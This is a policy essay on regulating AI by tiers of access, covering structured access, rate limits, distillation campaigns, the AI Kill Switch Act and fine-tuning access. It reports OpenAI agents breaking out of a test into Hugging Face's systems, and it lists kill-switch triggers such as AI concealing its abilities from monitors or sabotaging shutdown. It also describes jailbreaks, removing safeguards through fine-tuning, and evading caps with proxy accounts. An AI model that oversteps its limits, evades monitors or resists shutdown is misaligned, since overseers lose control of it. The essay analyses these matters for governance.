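# Regulating AI models by degree of access

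## What does it mean to regulate the degree of access to a model?

Regulating an artificial intelligence (AI) model by degree of access means setting how much of the model each user gets, rather than simply permitting or banning it. For example, a rule might let anyone ask the model questions, let a hospital also adapt it to its own records, and let only the company that built it hold a copy. AI companies have limited access to some of their models in this way since 2019, mostly on their own initiative. Lawmakers took up the idea later and borrowed much of the vocabulary from the companies and the researchers who studied them.

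### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights until its output improves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Anyone who has the file and computers powerful enough to run it can use or alter the model without asking the developer.

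Most users have only API (application programming interface) access to a model. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests over the network and get answers back. A chat website works the same way but has a friendlier interface. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can count, inspect and refuse requests, and can close accounts.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but "open source" means more than that. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes the formal definition, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It notes that many firms claim only some of these freedoms for their models, and with conditions attached.

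Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it costs far less than building a model from nothing. Users who can fine-tune a model without supervision can train away its safeguards, which are training or filtering meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks, such as writing malicious software. Even without fine-tuning, users may find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A provider that spots a new jailbreak on its own servers can change the filter the same day, but it can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible.

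### Why "available" is a poor description

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters on. When a filter detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber filters off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also announced a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on. Ordinary subscription plans were to include Fable 5 until 22 June, after which subscribers would pay by use. On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models after a US export-control directive.

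A yes or no can't describe whether the model was available on 10 June, because access depended on the user and the subject. A student could use it to write a program but would have got the weaker model for most questions about viruses. An engineer at a partner firm could ask it to attack a piece of software in order to repair it. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never set off a filter, so the public and the partners had the same access for most purposes and different access only in the few dangerous subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also gives unrestricted use of its cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

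The word fits open-weight models only a little better. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability (whether a developer has released something) from access (whether a given person can use it). Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta that anyone could download. Running even a compressed version at home took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting computers lowers that barrier, and small models run on a personal computer. I would not rely on cost as a control anyway, because it stops a poor university laboratory sooner than a rich criminal group.

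A developer can also release one part of a system and keep another closed. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* gives the example of a model whose code for producing answers is public but whose weights are not.

### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared the model would be used for fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI instead used what it called staged release. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model with 1.5 billion in November.

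OpenAI used the intervals between releases for study. Four research institutions worked with GPT-2 under legal agreements or through a protected interface, on questions such as how extremists might use it and whether readers could tell its text from a person's. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse but cautioned that they could not easily observe state-backed groups. They also reported that students at two universities had replicated the model. Because motivated people could rebuild it whatever OpenAI did, withholding the model did little more than delay access to it.

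Staged release mainly controls when people get access to a model. Only the partners had a given model until its release date, when everyone got it permanently. With the much larger GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights and had customers apply to use the model through an API. Any application built on it had to pass a review before it went live. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement: it earned money, it spared small firms the expense of running a huge model, and it let the company respond to misuse by cutting off access. The same restrictions therefore protect both revenue and the public.

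GPT-3 was soon available to different users on different terms. In September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced a licence for Microsoft to use the technology in its own products. By then the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications for access. By March 2022 OpenAI had dropped the waiting list, letting in far more people while still controlling how much each could use the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) attributes the removal of the waiting list to the company's growing confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse, and lists token quotas, rate limits and reviews of intended use among its tools. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which providers meter text, and a rate limit caps requests or output per unit of time.

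Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, set out the theory in *Structured Access* (2022). He describes a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent the user from causing harm with the system or escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. *Use controls* determine who may use the system, for what, when and how. They can be technical or procedural. For example, a developer who doesn't want the system used for medical diagnosis can remove medical content from the training data, or can vet customers and reject anyone planning to build a diagnostic tool. *Modification and reproduction controls* prevent the user from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building another like it.

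Shevlane's argument for this approach starts from the fact that a weights file is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who shares only information has to decide how much to reveal, and Shevlane holds that no amount is right, because users can do nothing with too little and can do harm with any amount that lets them do good. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and could use the complete chatbot. He also classes the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

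Structured access lets people use a model while the developer keeps the underlying information, such as the weights. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible. A developer who has kept the weights can still restrict what the model does, or withdraw it, after those effects appear.

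*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (a simple page or chat window), API access, downloadable, and fully open, which adds things like the training data. At several of these levels, the developer also chooses whether to give access to the public or only to a selected group. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study but harder for the developer to control. Solaiman thinks that limiting downloads to selected people works badly because they can pass the file on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access, and the weights leaked within 12 days.

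The gradient is a good corrective to "open or closed", but it has a fault as a guide to drafting rules. Staged release is a timetable. A company can stage an API as well as a download, and a single line that holds both puts *when* and *how* on the same scale. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, object on other grounds: a spectrum risks implying that what people can do with a model grows in proportion to its openness, and in the same way for every model. They break model access into three components instead:

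- *model aspects*, the things to which a developer might give access, such as weights, code, training data or outputs;
- *access styles*, the permissions attached to an aspect, such as sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying;
- *access groups*, the people concerned, from the company's own staff through governments and auditors to the general public.

To govern access, on this definition, is to decide which groups get which styles of access to which aspects, and under what circumstances.

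By then the US government had considered something close to this. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, reported on open weights for "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could also be used for dangerous purposes. The report's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* discusses how a government might limit them through a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on APIs and web interfaces. It describes a structured access regime as one that determines who may perform specific tasks, and names inference (running the model to get output), fine-tuning, and use in third-party applications. It also considers compulsory staged release, in which access widens as the developer evaluates the risks that appear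 after deployment.

The chapter says that restricting weights might make it harder to design a biological weapon, but would also slow research, including safety research. It adds that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not restrict weights too. NTIA favoured open models, but its report, as Kembery and colleagues summarise it, also advised the government to build up its capacity and consider alternatives as the technology developed.

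### The six parts of an access rule

NTIA's description of structured access covers who can use a model and which operations they can perform. GPT-2's release adds when access begins, and GPT-3's adds how much people can use the model, how fast, and whether the provider can revoke access. A complete access rule specifies all six. When a rule omits one, its writers have usually made that choice by accident.

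The table below writes the rules for four users of one imaginary model. I have invented the figures.

| User | Who qualifies | Which operations | How much | How fast | From when | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Anyone with a registered account | Questions and answers, all safeguards on | 2 million tokens a month | 1,000 tokens a minute | Day of public release | At once, for breach of terms |
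| Hospital | Licensed hospital, named staff | As the student, plus fine-tuning through the provider's interface | 500 million tokens a month | 200,000 tokens a minute | Three months after release | On 30 days' notice, so that wards can change systems |
| Security firm | Vetted firm, named engineers | Questions and answers with cyber safeguards lifted; no fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens a month | 500,000 tokens a minute | Two months before release, so that defenders can patch first | At once, on suspicion of misuse |
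| Foreign ministry | Ministry of a state that has signed an agreement | Holding the weights; running and fine-tuning them on its own servers | No cap the provider can enforce | As fast as the ministry's hardware allows | Twelve months after release | By agreement only; the provider cannot switch the copy off |

The ministry gets a copy of the model because it would be unlikely to send diplomatic papers through a foreign company's computers. The rest of its row shows the drawbacks of that privacy.

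"How much" and "how fast" are separate limits. With a volume cap *Q* and a speed cap *r*, a user can obtain at most the smaller of *Q* and *r* × *T* over a period of length *T*. The student's speed cap alone would allow 43.2 million tokens in a 30-day month of nonstop use, but the monthly cap of 2 million stops the student after 2,000 minutes at full speed, or about 33 hours. A volume cap alone would permit a sudden burst of use, while a speed cap alone would permit slow accumulation.

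Limits on volume, speed and time can be adjusted continuously. A regulator who finds 2 million tokens too generous can try 1.8 million, watch what happens and reverse the change. It can also move a start date by a week. Fine-tuning and possession of the weights are all-or-nothing, because a user either can change the weights or cannot, and half a weights file has no practical use. Once a user possesses the weights, the provider can no longer enforce limits on volume, speed or time, since it cannot meter or recall a copy on someone else's machine.

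The remaining columns combine on-or-off choices with adjustable ones. A list of admitted users can grow one name at a time, though each user is either on it or not. A notice period for withdrawal can be longer or shorter, but only if withdrawal is possible at all. Safeguards are on or off for each subject, but their strictness can also be adjusted. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters overcautious, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and planned to narrow them later. The difference between the two kinds of choice matters most when a regulator is unsure of the risk, because it can correct a bad setting the next month but probably cannot undo a mistaken decision to let someone take the weights.

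### Tiers by choice and tiers by law

An access tier is a fixed set of permissions for a class of users. The same tiers could appear in a company's price list or in a statute, but so far developers have mostly set their own, and they can change them for any reason. For example, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions on 23 June 2026 because of computing capacity, though to subscribers this would have been like any other limit on access. A developer's tiers also apply only to its own customers, who can switch to a competitor with looser limits.

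A legal duty to keep tiers of access would bind a supplier even when complying cost it money, would apply to rivals in the same jurisdiction, and would let an authority inspect compliance. Shevlane saw two ways for governments to intervene. They could regulate particular uses of AI and forbid developers to undermine those rules, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors. Or they could set the standards themselves, deciding which capabilities developers may offer, in what form, and to whom.

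The EU's AI Act puts obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out a way to meet them. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to that small number of providers. The code includes staged access among its possible safety measures. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarizes it, staged access starts with API access for registered users and widens after successful monitoring. Gilbert + Tobin presents the code's examples as measures a provider must consider, while another law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls them measures that may be appropriate. On either reading, the provider has to deal with the risk, and staged access is one of several ways to do so.

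In 2024, Kembery and colleagues found no major legislation that explicitly distinguished between styles of access. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators run three tiers, for learning, for exploration and for full-scale frontier AI. Anonymous use would be acceptable in the lowest tier, and only vetted organisations could use the highest. A system's capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its declared use and safety record each indicate a tier, and the system is placed in the highest one indicated. The scheme usefully sets out who may have a capability, whereas most existing rules set out what a developer must do. But it classifies systems before it considers users. Read strictly, it would have kept Fable 5 from the public because the underlying model was at the frontier, unless the regulator agreed to treat the same weights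 behind a filter as a different system.

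## What can limits on speed and volume prevent?

Every large provider already limits how fast and how much its customers can use a model, mostly to share out scarce computers and keep costs predictable. A regulator could use the same kind of limits. But because they apply regardless of what a request says, they can only prevent harms that take many requests or have to happen fast. Their weak point has turned out to be that they depend on the provider knowing which requests come from the same person.

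### How a rate limit works

A common design is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to *b* tokens, and each request uses one up. A token here is a permit to make a request, not a piece of a word. The provider adds new tokens at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, requests wait or fail. An account that starts with a full bucket can therefore make at most *b* + *rt* requests in time *t*. The bucket size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits the long-run pace. With a bucket of 50 and a refill of 2 a minute, a user can send 50 requests at once but no more than 2,930 in a day.

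Each account has its own bucket, so someone with *k* accounts can make *k*(*b* + *rt*) requests in time *t*, and someone who wants *N* requests in that time needs *N*/(*b* + *rt*) accounts. In the example, a million requests a day would take 342 accounts. If the provider halves the limit, the number of accounts needed about doubles, which is an obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

A provider can set one limit for each verified organisation rather than each login, so that a company with a thousand logins has no more capacity than a company with one. It can also cap the model's total output across all users, for example by fixing the number of computers that run it. False accounts can't get around a total cap, but the provider can't target the cap at particular users. A campaign that makes up 1% of the traffic will therefore continue even when the cap is low enough to hurt everyone else.

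Delaying each response affects some users far more than others. Suppose a reply takes *s* seconds and the provider adds a delay of *d* seconds. A user who needs each answer before asking the next question drops from 1/*s* requests a second to 1/(*s* + *d*). A user with *c* requests running at once gets *c*/(*s* + *d*), and can recover the old pace by raising *c*. An AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps) usually works in sequence, because its next command depends on the result of the last. A ten-second delay adds 83 minutes to an agent's 500-step job, but only ten seconds for someone who collects 500 unrelated answers by sending all the questions at once. Without a limit on simultaneous requests, delay therefore slows agents, including honest ones, and does almost nothing to prevent copying.

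The provider can also hold a finished answer for review, as the United States once held back sharp commercial satellite images for 24 hours. A reviewer can stop a single dangerous answer, which a cap can't do, and the delay only gives the reviewer time to judge it. Someone who spends a minute on each answer gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so a provider with millions of daily requests has to choose carefully which answers to hold.

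### Which harms need volume

Halving the number of messages a spammer can send roughly halves the number of people reached, and so the damage. A cap should work even better against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier needs a large collection of answers before the copy is worth having, so a cap that kept the collection small enough would prevent nearly all of the harm. But a cap can't prevent the harm from a request for the one missing step in making a toxin, because the first good answer does the damage and any cap that leaves the model usable allows one answer.

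A cap on use can still help if the model's safeguards fail only occasionally. If each jailbreak attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one attempt in a thousand works, a user with 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of success, and a user with 50 attempts has about a 5% chance. Users can weaken this protection by opening extra accounts, and a cap no longer provides it once somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the first attempt.

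The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) only partly fit this pattern. The company describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and judges how much its Claude models contributed to the attackers' speed, scale and depth.

Limits on speed and volume are most clearly suited to preventing fraud that depends on high volume. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose supposedly human members were mostly Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, its 4,700 fake members sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day, to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, so a filter that reads conversations one at a time had little to detect. A cap on the studio's total use would have reduced the number of victims roughly in proportion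 if Anthropic had been able to identify the studio as one customer. That was difficult because the studio got its access through resellers and kept rotating it.

Limits on speed and volume are less useful against mass scanning when ordinary software does the scanning. A French-speaking criminal in the same report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside, using TruffleHog, an ordinary secret-finding program, on ten rented servers. A model can help write a pipeline like this in an afternoon, and the pipeline then runs without it, so a cap on the model would have slowed the programming but not the scan. Caps are more useful where the model itself has to read each piece of software to find a flaw.

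Speed mattered in several of the break-ins. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group had agents watch whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Slower models would give defenders more time to notice an intruder or distribute a fix, but would also slow the defenders' own agents unless they had a faster tier.

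The biological cases show that a worrying project can need very little volume. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The findings could help someone weaken or strengthen a virus, and Anthropic's filters let the request through because the application was explicitly about weakening. Another researcher, working on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, about the pace of a diligent person with an assistant. No plausible cap would have caught either of them. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, which restrict who gets answers rather than how many answers each user gets.

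No published study appears to have measured how misuse changes as a cap tightens or a delay lengthens. Anthropic uses speed, scale and depth as headings for case studies, which it chose because they were notable. A provider could test the effect of limits fairly cheaply by randomly assigning different ones to new accounts and comparing what the accounts it later bans had managed to do. For now, the argument for caps rests on reasoning about how each harm occurs and on counts of the misuse that companies happened to catch.

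### The distillation campaigns

Distillation should be the strongest case for a volume limit, and it also has the best data. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply).

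That comes to about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not publish the length of the campaigns, but even if they had all taken place within a single month, each account would have averaged only 22 exchanges a day. Many office workers use a chatbot more than that. The imaginary student in the previous section had a cap of 2 million tokens a month, enough for about 2,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, or about three times the average fraudulent account's total.

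The average combines companies that made very different numbers of exchanges: MiniMax made over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. A tight cap would have forced Moonshot to open more accounts, but the February evidence suggests this was not hard. Anthropic found one proxy network (a business that resells access while hiding the real customer) running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

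A per-account cap would therefore probably not have stopped the February campaigns. To cut the average account's exchanges to a tenth, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to 67 in total, which an honest customer could use up in a day or two.

Later campaigns were much larger and made more exchanges per account. In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* gives the letter's figures as nearly 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, or about 1,150 per account. By September Anthropic's figure for Alibaba had risen to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per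 account, more than the average February account made in total.

At that intensity, a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have cut the output of those 3,500 accounts by almost nine-tenths. But the operators would have needed only 30,000 accounts to get back to 3 million exchanges a day, not many more than the number in the June letter. A cap at this level pushes a campaign back towards the February pattern of many accounts with few exchanges each. It raises the operators' costs and gives the provider more time and investigators more accounts to connect.

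Some ways of distilling a model avoid the provider's limits. According to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), the five campaigns in Anthropic's September report totalled nearly 200 million exchanges. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the methods, which included using stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, and secretly rerouting a company's own customers to Claude. Some laboratories also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Limits on speed and volume cannot prevent this, because the laboratory gets the transcripts without sending the provider any requests.

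Not every campaign needs millions of exchanges. An April 2026 report by the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party cites a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini. At February's average per account, about 150 accounts could send 100,000 prompts. If a copier wants only one narrow skill, copying may become worthwhile at a volume too low for any commercial cap to prevent.

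US officials have endorsed the companies' account. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. The memo said that the attackers used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and that the government would share intelligence with US companies, according to Particle.news' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy U.S. AI Models*. Kratsios also argued that copied abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports.

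Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations, because it competes with the companies it names and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Its attributions rest on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms, and outsiders can't check most of this evidence. But who ran the accounts hardly matters for judging caps. Anthropic could count the accounts and their exchanges from its own records, and those counts show how easily a large customer can pass for thousands of small ones.

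In September, US security agencies recommended treating usage volume as a possible sign of copying. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six firms and advises providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests, and throughput on the scale of a large business. It also urges providers to share information, because the copiers spread their traffic over several companies and cloud platforms and switch automatically when one route closes. A provider that sees only its own share of the traffic might not notice anything unusual.

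Tracking usage seems more useful for detecting suspicious patterns than for cutting users off at a fixed limit. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is harmless by itself but stands out when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Detection also has limits. Fable 5 launched with a filter against attempts to copy its abilities, but the agencies report that Moonshot still extracted significant data from it.

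### Caps tied to verified identity

If each usable identity costs an attacker *c*, and the provider allows each identity *Q* requests, then a campaign of *N* requests costs *cN*/*Q* in identities alone. The provider can raise that cost by lowering *Q*, but this also tightens the limit on every honest customer. Raising *c* instead has little effect on most honest customers, since each of them needs only one identity.

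Under the student's cap of about 2,000 exchanges a month, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba over three months would have required about 25,000 identities. If a false account costs $10, a hypothetical price, the total is $250,000, which is trivial for a large company. If the provider requires a registered business, a named officer and a traceable payment, a convincing fake might instead cost $1,000. The total would then be $25 million, and 25,000 people or shell companies would have to pass inspection. In this example, the hundredfold increase comes entirely from verification and does not change what an honest user may do.

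Verification would also help heavy legitimate users, whom flat caps hurt most. A security firm checking a million lines of its clients' code looks much like a criminal searching for flaws, and a university testing a model on a long set of questions looks much like someone trying to copy the model. Even at its peak, an account in the Alibaba campaign made about 26,000 exchanges a month. At 1,000 tokens each, that is a twentieth of what the imaginary hospital in the previous section was allowed, so any single cap low enough to stop the account would also be too low for the hospital. A provider that knows who the hospital is can give it a larger allowance than unknown customers get.

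The weak point is that verified customers can pass their access on to others. The House Select Committee describes a Chinese market in which one wholesaler, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of API use a day. Another reseller appears to use accounts tied to US universities. Thieves can also use the access of a customer who has passed every check. One group in Anthropic's September report used an API key stolen from a victim for roughly three weeks. A cap on the victim organisation's use would have limited what the thieves could do with the key, if the cap had been close to the organisation's normal use.

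Bans don't reliably keep customers out either. Anthropic banned a platform that served virologists in regions where the company doesn't sell Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. A strict identity rule at one company moves such customers to another, which is a reason for a rule that binds every company.

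Verification also burdens honest users. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited those routes most, but these are also the users with the least money and paperwork. Compulsory identification would most harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, so it makes sense to keep a small allowance for anonymous use and require identification only above it.

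The security agencies propose that providers subtly degrade their answers to suspected copiers. A business wrongly marked as a copier would go on paying for worse answers, perhaps for months, without finding out, whereas a business that hits a cap knows it and can complain. If a law allowed providers to do this, it would need to include a way for verified customers to ask about their status.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

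So far, companies have set these limits themselves. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the US government order a company to slow a model or switch it off. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system, or a product built on one, offers the system to others over a network, and had at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial services are exempt. A developer that only posts weights for others to download seems to fall outside the bill, since it provides no hosted service. The revenue test also leaves a gap at the start of a model's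 life. If officials apply the test to each model separately, a system launched in June would have no revenue from the previous year and would not be covered until January at the earliest. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could close the gap.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill itself obliges the Secretary to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. But the Secretary must only consider requiring throttling, which means slowing a model or restricting its use, as one of several graduated measures.

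| Measure | Must the company be able to do it? | Could the Secretary order it after a covered incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the model, restrict user access or reduce its computing power | Only if the Secretary's rules require it | Probably, as a "proportionate" action |
| Disable one capability | Only if the Secretary's rules require it | Probably, as a "proportionate" action |
| Move users to a backup or an earlier version | Only if the Secretary's rules require it | Probably, as a "proportionate" action |
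| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the model from producing output, or end user access | Yes | Yes |
| Shut the system down | Yes | Yes |

The bill allows any proportionate action and says that this "may include" the measures in the mandatory list. A court could read that as permission for milder steps, such as ordering a slowdown. But such an order would achieve little if the company had never built the means to carry it out. The sponsors could fix this by moving a few lines of the bill.

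The same finding unlocks every step. Acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. The possible incidents are:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
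- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A credible risk of an incident is enough to trigger the graduated measures under the company's own framework, if the Secretary requires one, but it is not enough for an emergency order. This is odd, because slowing a system down is most useful while officials are still unsure whether something is wrong. After ten deaths, they will presumably want to shut the system down completely.

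The list is also about models that misbehave, but most of the harms in this section come from models that do what their users ask. A jailbroken model that helped a criminal do $100 million of damage might count as unintended conduct. A distillation campaign would not fit easily under any heading, since the model is only answering questions. The House Select Committee has separately proposed a legal definition of "adversarial distillation" that would cover copying that breaks a provider's terms, uses false credentials or gets around access controls. The definition sets no minimum number of requests, so it would cover a campaign however thinly the copier spread the requests.

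A company under an order must preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ordinary violations carry civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order can bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 days' income from the model.

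Much of the harm from an order would fall on customers. A hospital that runs its records through a model can't cope if an order suddenly makes the model ten times slower because a stranger's agent has misbehaved. TechTarget advises technology chiefs to consider such interventions in their supplier contracts now, before any law requires it. The bill does require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Suspending one account or one pattern of use would spare most customers, but the provider would again need to know which accounts belong together.

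The bill's sponsors cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in testing and covers only systems offered to others, but the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government might argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents reached another company's computers, but it would still have to show that the bill covered the unreleased model.

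In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise the bill lapses in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Lieu's party controls.

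## What changes when outsiders may fine-tune or inspect a model?

Limits on speed and volume suit users who send requests and read replies, but other users need deeper access. A hospital may want to train a model further on its own records, and an auditor may want to see what happens inside it while it answers. Such access gives users more ways to copy or alter the model and often makes it harder for the provider to judge what they are doing.

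### Five steps from text to weights

Text-only access, which researchers call black-box access, is enough to run a standard test, search for jailbreaks or distill the model. The provider can read every input and output.

The next level of access adds output probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. A text-only user sees only the chosen token. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Certainly" once in a thousand tries. A text-only tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this happen, while one who sees the probabilities could read 0.001 off a single reply.

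Probabilities also let a researcher calculate perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a real text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. But each reply also gives more information to anyone trying to copy the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, among the data that could help someone train a replica. The provider still sees each request, but not what the user calculates from the probabilities.

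With fine-tuning on the provider's servers, the user uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the tuned copy. A hospital can get a model that follows its own style of record-keeping, and an auditor can look for abilities that the model's safeguards normally hide. Fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards, but here the provider can see the examples, test the tuned copy, monitor its use and delete it.

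Inspection lets outsiders read a model's activations, the numbers its parts produce while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one request to the next. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Text-only tests can show only that it didn't pander in the cases the auditor tried. With activations, the auditor can train a small program to guess from the model's internal state whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program fails, that is better evidence that the model won't pander, although a more capable program might have succeeded.

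The risk is that a user who collects enough internal measurements may be able to reconstruct some of the weights. The provider can record which parts of the model the user reads, but it is much harder to infer the user's purpose from a million numbers than from a paragraph of text.

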